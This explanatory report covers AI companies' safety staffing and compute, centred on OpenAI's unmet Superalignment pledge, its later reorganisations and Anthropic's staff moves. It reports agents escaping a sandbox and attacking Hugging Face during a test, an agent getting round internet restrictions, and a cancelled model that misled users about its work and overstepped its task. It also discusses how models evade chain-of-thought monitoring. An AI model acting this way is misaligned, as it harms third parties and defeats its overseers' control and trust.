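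Leike knew in 2023 that a good automated researcher could also make models more capable. He expected that if both fields gained equally from automation, alignment would benefit more because it had far fewer people. This holds if equal gains means the same amount of added labor, but not if it means the same percentage increase. Suppose 20 people work on alignment and 200 on capabilities. If AI adds the equivalent of 100 researchers to each group, the ratio improves from 1:10 to 1:2.5. If AI doubles what each person can do, the ratio stays at 1:10 and more capable models arrive sooner.

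Alignment research may also gain less than capability research from the same tools, because its results are harder to score. Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many ideas because each took only about 30 minutes to train, but more serious failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days. The researchers warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats the question as unresolved and proposes that companies collect data on it.

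A company can choose what share of its AI agents and compute to give to alignment research. It can also choose when its newest model starts work. For example, delaying a new model's use in research would give alignment researchers more time to study it before it helps build the next one.

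## OpenAI's Superalignment team, July 2023 to May 2024

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a share of its compute to the alignment of superintelligence and set up the Superalignment team to lead the work. It closed the team ten months later, and people who had worked there said the team had received only a small part of the promised compute.

### A four-year goal

The team replaced an earlier idea of endowing a prize. In meetings in the spring of 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stopped talking about the prize and began to argue for a team inside the company. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length.

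Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. He had also helped create AlexNet, the image classifier that the team later used as a weak teacher. Leike had worked on human feedback at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in early 2021 and becoming its head of alignment. His alignment team had two groups, one that worked on OpenAI's most capable models at the time and one that worked on problems that did not exist yet. The Superalignment team continued the second group's work. Most of the old alignment team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

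Leike expected the team to grow from about 20 people to perhaps 30 by the end of 2023, and thought it unlikely to pass 100 within four years. OpenAI mainly wanted to recruit machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment.

OpenAI wanted the core technical problems solved by mid-2027. In an August 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike called the four years a middle ground. Nobody knew how much time there was, and the team wanted an ambitious deadline that it could still meet. He gave Filan a rough timetable:

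- By mid-2025, the team would have a good idea of which techniques could align an automated researcher.
- By mid-2026, it would have mostly finished building that researcher.
- By mid-2027, it would have used the researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

The timetable depended on better models. The team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough to be very useful. Leike said slow progress in capabilities would delay the project but also make it less urgent. If the models arrived on time and the team still missed its goal, it would have to tell the public.

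### What OpenAI promised

In its announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to superintelligence alignment. Leike told Wiblin that "secured" meant all the compute the company could use at the time or had already ordered, so the promise didn't cover later purchases. When Filan asked whether the share would stay at about 20% as the company grew, Leike said that depended on how things went, and that the team could ask for more.

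A share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 is much smaller than the same share of what it would go on to use. OpenAI did not publish the quantities in its announcement, so the figures here are assumed. If the company had secured 100 units of compute, it promised 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. The example also assumes that OpenAI's total use triples every year.

| Year | Total use (assumed) | Promised compute, spread evenly | Share of that year's use |
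|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 units | 5 units | 10% |
| 2 | 150 units | 5 units | 3.3% |
| 3 | 450 units | 5 units | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1,350 units | 5 units | 0.4% |
| All four | 2,000 units | 20 units | 1% |

In this example OpenAI could keep its promise in full and still spend only 1% of its compute on the problem.

Many readers thought the pledge was much larger. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", omitting the words "to date". The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, took it to be 20% of the company's computing resources. In the example, a fifth of everything OpenAI used would be 400 units, 20 times the literal promise.

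The team's members did not know how to calculate it either. Jeremy Kahn's 2024 Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a source who said nobody had told them whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or even 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the example, 20% of the secured compute every year comes to 80 units. If the bulk came in the fourth year, the total would be 20 units, and the team might get only one unit in its first year, or 2% of that year's use.

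Getting most of the compute later would have suited the research in some ways, because a team still developing its methods needs enough for experiments at first and far more later. In August 2023 Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing alignment methods was really ready to run at scale. He had already told Filan that the team still had a lot to learn about using the compute wisely.

It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. When Wiblin suggested that Leike's team might have extremely high compute per person, Leike replied that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He said his team might develop a method that another team, better at large-scale engineering, would then run at great expense.

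Leike still regarded the promise as serious. He thought it might exceed all other investments in alignment combined, and he pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to make it. When Filan asked why the company had chosen 20% and not 5% or 80%, Leike answered that the number had to be large enough to show commitment, but that a much larger one might have made people doubt whether OpenAI could deliver it while still training frontier models.

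### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its main duty was to promote the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people.

In May 2026, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about his part in Altman's removal. He had been considering the removal for at least a year, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, so he was already thinking about it when he agreed to lead the Superalignment team. At the board's request, he had written a document, 52 pages long by his account, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He testified that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal",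 including safe AGI. Neither CNA nor the other press account of the testimony mentions a dispute over the team's compute.

The board's decision to remove Altman stood for five days. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, moved to hire Altman. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) recounts that Sutskever signed a petition for Altman's return because he believed the company would otherwise be destroyed. Altman came back, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

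Kahn's sources said that after late November Sutskever had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it, though some press reports said he was leading it remotely. The sources also said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. The team kept working under Leike. In December it published its first paper, on weak-to-strong generalization, and launched a grant programme for outside researchers. It also worked on models that critique computer code.

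Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after the November crisis, while another said the trouble had been there from the beginning. Both accounts could be partly right. If the shortage began in November, the team suffered mainly because its protector had fallen out with the chief executive. If it began earlier, OpenAI was holding back compute even while a co-founder on its board was asking for it.

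### The closure

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and he later founded his own company. On 15 May, Leike posted "I resigned" without an explanation, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

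OpenAI then told the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. Just over a fifth of the four years had passed, and the first date on Leike's timetable was still a year away, so the team had not failed at its goal in any way an outsider could measure.

Salib treated the departures as evidence that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. In his view, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about superintelligence to work, because it had the most capable models to study and a great deal of money. Leike and Sutskever could also have moved to well-paid capabilities research there if safety work had become unnecessary. By this reasoning, they would have left only if they thought the company had abandoned safety work.

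The argument is more convincing for Leike, who gave that reason publicly, than for Sutskever, who had tried and failed to remove the chief executive. That would be enough to end most careers at a company, whatever its safety policy. Salib wrote within days of the closure, before Sutskever testified. He considered whether people inside OpenAI might have come to disagree about the risk, but thought it irresponsible to disband the team so soon even in that case.

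Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a joint reply and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn interpreted this as a shift in emphasis from working out how to make later, more powerful models safe to testing models already in development.

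### The reported shortage

Leike wrote in public posts that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months. He said it sometimes struggled for compute, which made the research harder and harder to do. He did not give a figure or accuse OpenAI of breaking the promise.

The more detailed accounts come mostly from people who would not be named. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work, and they described a process with two steps:

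1. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter. The Superalignment team got its share through this ordinary process, and the share was far below 20%.
2. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, for new projects. Senior staff routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests.

The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. One source said the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. OODA Loop repeated an account from an unnamed team member, who also said that OpenAI had often denied requests for just a fraction of the promised compute.

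Kahn's sources said they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company or both. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this clause and that OpenAI had never used it. Still, the clause gave the sources a reason to stay anonymous, so their anonymity alone does not suggest that the story is weak.

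Two years later, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that its actual resources were "between one and two per cent of the company's compute". This is a share of OpenAI's total compute, not of the compute it had promised the team. It is unclear from the passage whether the total is what OpenAI had secured in July 2023 or what it was running later.

Using the figures assumed earlier, 1% to 2% of the first year's use is 0.5 to 1 unit. If the percentage refers to the 100 secured units, it is 1 to 2 units. An even schedule would have provided 5 units. Either way, the team got less than half of an even share, and possibly only a tenth. Neither amount breaks the literal promise, because OpenAI had more than three years left to provide the rest.

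A percentage of compute also does not reflect the quality of the chips. A researcher on the team told Farrow and Marantz that most of its compute was on the company's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work. OpenAI disputes this, but its denial does not address the 1% to 2% figure.

According to the same investigation, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is a report of a private conversation, so it is weaker evidence than a public statement from Murati would be. If the account is accurate, her remark contradicts what Leike told Filan in July 2023, when he defended 20% as a number OpenAI could manage. Leike also told the New Yorker, under his own name, that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

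Both investigations reported that the team received far less than 20%, and OpenAI has published no figure that contradicts them. They may share some sources, though, since only a few dozen people could have known. Nobody has published the budgets. The evidence that the team was short of compute is therefore strong, but the exact percentage is an estimate from memory by people who were unhappy with the outcome.

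### OpenAI's case for a wider promise

In July 2024, a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would honour its 20% compute commitment, what steps it would take and, if it did not plan to keep to 20%, what percentage it was giving to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company continued to uphold its promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not just for one team. Altman repeated this in a post on 1 August, writing of "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV).

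OpenAI has good evidence for part of this. It wrote in the original announcement that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin the same thing months before any dispute. OpenAI had not clearly promised all of the compute to the Superalignment team, though many people inside and outside the company thought it had.

But the purpose of the compute changed. In 2023 OpenAI had promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and had described the safety of current products as separate, existing work. By August 2024 the company was counting compute for AI safety in general, which could include the product safety work it needed anyway to sell ChatGPT. Neither Kwon's answer nor Altman's post listed the projects that counted or gave the amount of compute they had used so far.

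Even under this wider definition, OpenAI might not have reached a fifth. Leike told Wiblin that training GPT-3 with RLHF took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain it, and that the proportion for GPT-4 was smaller still. Experiments and safety tests would add to that, and later models may have needed much more. But product alignment as OpenAI practised it in 2023 took little compute, so a company that wanted to devote 20% to safety would have needed other safety work to use it on.

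Spreading alignment work across teams has practical benefits. Another group may know much better how to run a large training job, and a method is of little use if the people who build the models never adopt it. Leike said that a benefit of working at OpenAI was being close to these other teams, because he needed feedback on whether his team's techniques were useful. A separate team can also become isolated, especially if its only influential member leaves.

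The disadvantage of spreading the work across product teams is that researchers then work to those teams' deadlines. Problems in a model due for release next month will usually seem more urgent than problems in a system that doesn't exist yet, and there is no longer a manager whose whole job is to ask for compute to work on the future system. Spreading the work would explain why the Superalignment team did not receive the full 20%, but not why OpenAI turned down the team's much smaller requests, if Kahn's sources are right that it did.

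### Why nobody could enforce the promise

OpenAI's public announcement of the promise left out nearly everything needed to check it. It did not state how much compute the company had secured by July 2023, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out what 20% of it was. It gave no schedule, so OpenAI could give the team almost nothing for three years and still claim to be on course for mid-2027. It also did not name a team as the recipient or define which work counted, so the company could later answer complaints from one team by pointing to compute it had given other teams.

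The promise was subject to the same quarterly budget as everything else at OpenAI. The executives who decided on the team's requests were also responsible for the company's products, and Kahn's sources did not describe any way for the team to appeal outside that chain. The team might have been able to appeal to the board while Sutskever sat on it, but he was no longer a member after November 2023. Staff who wanted to complain publicly had to consider the risk to their shares.

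OpenAI's promise of compute would have been much easier to check if it had specified the number of chip-hours per quarter, the type of chip and the kind of research. If OpenAI had also published the totals, outsiders could have seen the first missed quarter by the autumn of 2023. Such a promise would have given OpenAI less freedom to move chips when its needs changed, which is a real drawback for a company whose main expense is compute.

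## OpenAI's safety teams since the Superalignment team closed

OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its other safety teams in the two years after it closed the Superalignment team, and by July 2026 they were part of its research organisation. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company's systems during a test. It then slowed training, moved compute to safety work and cancelled a model release.

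### Where each team's work went

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Its economic research went to the company's chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. By March 2025 Brundage was publicly accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting its approach to launching GPT-2 in 2019 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

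Mission Alignment was a small team that helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI closed it in February 2026 and reassigned its members. Both teams mostly advised and explained, so closing them probably disrupted less technical research than closing the Superalignment team had.

The Preparedness team had a more technical job: assessing whether new models posed catastrophic risks, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designing ways to contain those risks. OpenAI removed the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024 without a public announcement, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the team by the following spring. A spokesperson said at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

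In March 2026, Sam Altman stopped directly overseeing safety and security so that he could concentrate on raising capital and building data centres, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post that relies on reporting by The Information. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety, and Greg Brockman took over security.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems. His work had covered model alignment, rule-based rewards for training and tests for dangerous capabilities. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety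 systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) summarised that report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and then added OpenAI's denial. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

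The two accounts largely agree on the new arrangement. According to the Financial Times, senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The accounts differ on whether these people still make up a Preparedness team. In practice, it matters more whether someone has to consider all three areas together and can delay a model over what they find. Jain is the only person OpenAI named who oversees all three, and she had also taken over the rest of Heidecke's job.

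### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the test was about cybersecurity and that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents took part in the break-in. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their websites.

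OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the agents did not try to manipulate people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. Kutasov and colleagues had studied the same problem at Anthropic.

Brockman said soon afterwards that the attack was "indicative of the times we are in" and suggested that companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September, the interviewer asked him why OpenAI had not tested its own sandbox when it had been warning since February about models with hacking skills.

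Brockman answered that the models had found very creative ways out. He said that some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a much more secure sandbox after the company began planning for such models early in the year. If so, either the July test did not use that sandbox or the models got out of it too. He accepted that OpenAI could perhaps have prioritized security a couple of months earlier, but thought the company would have achieved much less with the weaker models of that time.

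OpenAI set out its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped all runs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

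The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure in money, chip-hours or weeks of lost work. The attack was one cause of the delay. Another was OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to what models can do. Axios notes that Astra was not involved in the attack.

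Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so some training runs and other uses of models with tools went unmonitored. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one OpenAI calls Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

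### What the new percentages count

Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in August that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the change as a shift of resources towards safety. Chen told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety work.

That figure measures something different from the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, although it sounds much smaller. The 20% the company cited in August 2026 measures something else again.

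| Figure | Percentage of what | What the compute is for | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, promised in July 2023 | Compute OpenAI had secured by then | Superintelligence alignment; from 2024, OpenAI described it as safety work in general | Four years |
| Roughly 20%, August 2026 | The compute used to run the models under monitoring | The monitoring itself | For as long as the monitoring runs |
| 5 to 10%, Chen's range in 2026 | OpenAI's compute | Safety work | A shift already made, with no fixed total |

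The smaller percentage could amount to more compute. In the earlier example, where OpenAI's use of compute triples every year, the full promise is 20 units and the company uses 1,350 units in the fourth year. If it used 5 to 10% of those units on safety work throughout that year, safety work would get about 68 to 135 units, or three to seven times the entire promise. The difference would be smaller if OpenAI's use of compute grew more slowly.

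However, Chen's figure covers safety work in general, while the original promise was for superintelligence alignment. Safety work could include the new monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total compute is monitored. If monitoring uses compute equal to 20% of what it monitors, it would use 5% of total compute at 25% coverage and 10% at 50% coverage. Monitoring alone could therefore account for Chen's whole range, without any increase in research on how to supervise future systems.

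His figure also gives only the change, not the total. Safety work would have gained 6 points whether it rose from 2% to 8% of compute or from 10% to 16%. The starting level is especially important because, according to the two reports, the Superalignment team received far less than OpenAI had promised.

Outsiders can't check Chen's figure without knowing OpenAI's total compute, its allocation before and after the shift, and which projects it counts as safety. The company let CrowdStrike help review the attack and let METR and Redwood Research assess how the models behaved, according to The Next Web. An auditor with similar access to compute records could check the allocation, though none has yet. Chen's 2026 figure improves on the 2023 promise because it describes compute that had already moved, but OpenAI could move that compute back without breaking any commitment.

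### The case for slowing down

In his 6 September essay, Pachocki argued that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. He wrote that, for now, being able to check whether alignment methods worked is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

He divided current methods into two broad groups. One rewards good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. The other builds on good examples in the text a model learns from. Later training on very hard goals can weaken the effect of those examples, because the model may learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

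OpenAI has mainly checked models for bad intentions by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The company tries not to reward or punish this text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki wrote that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

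He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and that auditors, governments or international bodies would eventually enforce shared standards. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

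The same day, OpenAI published figures showing how far it had already gone in that direction. Its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The company had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay appeared.

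On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe enough. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that pacing does not mean stopping and that the company was "excited by ideas like independent auditors".

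Later that month OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models again, after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A few days later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, went beyond its task without asking, and used outside tools when this could be risky. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI treated the halt and the cancellation as separate matters.

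The cancelled model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and was less inclined to avoid work. But it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to reporting summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Jain described the choice as a trade-off, since OpenAI wanted a model that respects its limits but still persists when a task gets hard.

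This is some of the best evidence that safety tests could override a product plan in 2026, because the company gave up a release shortly before its planned date. But customers were about to use the model and would probably have noticed some of its problems themselves. The decision is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI is willing to fund research that has no product attached.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models passed each capability threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far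 exceeded human understanding. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

To set the thresholds, they favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

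perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives each one a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

Pachocki acknowledges that different companies' perplexity values are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The second weakness is serious because much recent progress has come from such reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

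Altman and Brockman cited the September halt as a safety decision that put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. They said OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocked Altman for voicing concern about progress that his own company was driving. Shared standards would partly answer this criticism, because a company that slowed down would lose less ground to its competitors. But OpenAI can also limit its own models without an agreement, as it did in August and September.

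### The whole picture, or a place beside the models

In the article on Preparedness, Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. This matters most for dangers that span several specialties. A cybersecurity specialist might consider a model's hacking skills manageable because a monitor will read its reasoning, while a monitoring engineer might accept a weaker monitor because the sandbox is secure. Each judgement depends on someone else's safeguard. In the Hugging Face attack, several safeguards failed together when the models ignored the limits of their task and escaped the sandbox.

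But even by the Financial Times's account, Preparedness still existed when the attack happened, so its reported closure cannot have caused the attack, and having a dedicated team did not prevent it. A separate team can also see a problem without being able to act on it. The Superalignment team had a clear purpose and its own leaders, yet it could not get the compute it asked for.

Brockman argues for integration. He told Stratechery that OpenAI sets standards for safety, security, alignment and capability, and wants to advance them together. He said the first three are now almost the bottleneck in development. He also said that responding to cyber risk had required teams to work together much more closely, and that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. Security work is different from alignment research, but the move shows how quickly the company can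 reassign staff when its leaders consider a problem urgent.

Pachocki's technical reason for keeping the fields together is that progress in alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to broader AI progress. Two of his examples are RLHF, which was key to training early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only with reasoning models. A safety team far from this work would probably learn about such opportunities late.

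Some of OpenAI's new procedures also give safety work direct influence over how its models are trained and used. Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them, according to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. When the company moved paused projects to more secure computers, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. By contrast, most of the Superalignment team's compute was reportedly on the oldest chips.

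The main weakness of this arrangement is that the same managers are responsible for both progress and caution. Jain's teams report to Glaese, who also has research responsibilities, so a dispute between research and safety leaders may never reach anyone outside the research organisation. In his interview, Brockman discusses shared standards but not who would win such a dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman's New Yorker profile, in which he said his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. His remark makes it less reassuring to rely on the judgement of a few executives.

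The strongest examples of integration working also came after a public failure, when OpenAI was under close scrutiny. David Robinson, a safety transparency lead who resigned from the company, calls its approach reactive in an essay reported by Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The Next Web reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the August effort looked genuine, but said whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI was then preparing to go public, which could add to that pressure.

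On balance, the record supports integrating safety work with model development for problems that appear in the next model. A safety evaluator close to training can find such a problem in time to fix it, and the people who must act on the finding are in the same organisation. The record gives less support for integrating work on superintelligence, where no release date forces a decision. Pachocki still wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, much as the Superalignment team planned, but his essay names no team, deadline or share of compute. OpenAI's August post promises to invest "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no amount. The limits Altman and Brockman propose would rise only as confidence in that research grows, so OpenAI now has a commercial reason to fund it, provided it holds its models to those limits.

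## Anthropic's safety staffing, computing budget and training delay

Anthropic is a better test than OpenAI of whether a company can sustain research on controlling superintelligence, because its founders started it in large part out of concern about safety. OpenAI already had a popular product to develop when it set up its Superalignment team. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped pioneer OpenAI's GPT-3 project before he left, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Anthropic began in 2021 with no revenue. By July 2025 it was bringing in nearly $4.5 billion a year but still making a loss. Most of the revenue came from companies that built its models into their own products.

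Anthropic, which Jan Leike joined after he left OpenAI, has produced much of the recent published work on auditing models for hidden goals, interpreting their internal activity and automating alignment research. Some of this research now helps Anthropic audit models before release, so the company has a commercial as well as a scientific reason to pay for that work.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that safety can become something AI companies compete on. He calls this a "race to the top". The business funds the research and supplies current models to study, and the company's example puts pressure on its rivals.

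In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei describes how that pressure works. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports on risk help the public judge the whole industry. Many candidates also choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do.

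This is plausible in a field where companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. In his response to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the method but notes that candidates want to show they fit Anthropic's culture. They may therefore overstate how much a practice influenced them, and other companies may overestimate its importance.

The best recent example is the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published in September, the same week that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from the company drew wide attention. The evaluators are supposed to check safety practices, report incidents and assess how the company trains its models. OpenAI then made the same commitment, and a White House accord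 recommended similar steps across the industry. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have so far not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that a safety-minded company that takes the lead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works for a company that is behind, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues from this that a company that can set an example from second place has less need to race for first. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, so raising other companies to those standards would not justify speeding up the field. Whether Anthropic has reduced the overall risk depends on what its rivals would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

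### Who moved, and to what work

Anthropic moved staff towards safety and security several times in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security work, starting in April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that some moved to reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the numbers from Amodei's November essay.

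| When | Who moved | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | About 150 engineers | Product teams | Security, reliability and privacy |
| Before 30 November | Dozens of technical staff | Mainly reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
| Announced on 30 November | More than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders | Not specified | The same four areas |

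The rows may overlap. By September Anthropic had already given some pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, and Amodei's "dozens" could include them.

The second move most directly affects capabilities research. Pretraining and reinforcement learning make models more able, and inference teams make them cheaper and faster to run. Moving people from these teams to safety work slows that progress somewhat, as well as adding to safety. They also bring useful skills. For example, an engineer who has built reinforcement learning tasks knows how a badly designed one can teach a model to cheat.

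Alignment is only one of the four areas that received staff. Security staff keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Monitoring staff watch what models do in use, and safeguards staff block attempts at misuse. This work is worthwhile, but a company could do it very well and still not know how to supervise a system smarter than its staff. Mathur gives no breakdown, so alignment could have received most of the 100 or only a few. She also doesn't give the earlier size of the alignment teams, so readers can't tell how much they grew.

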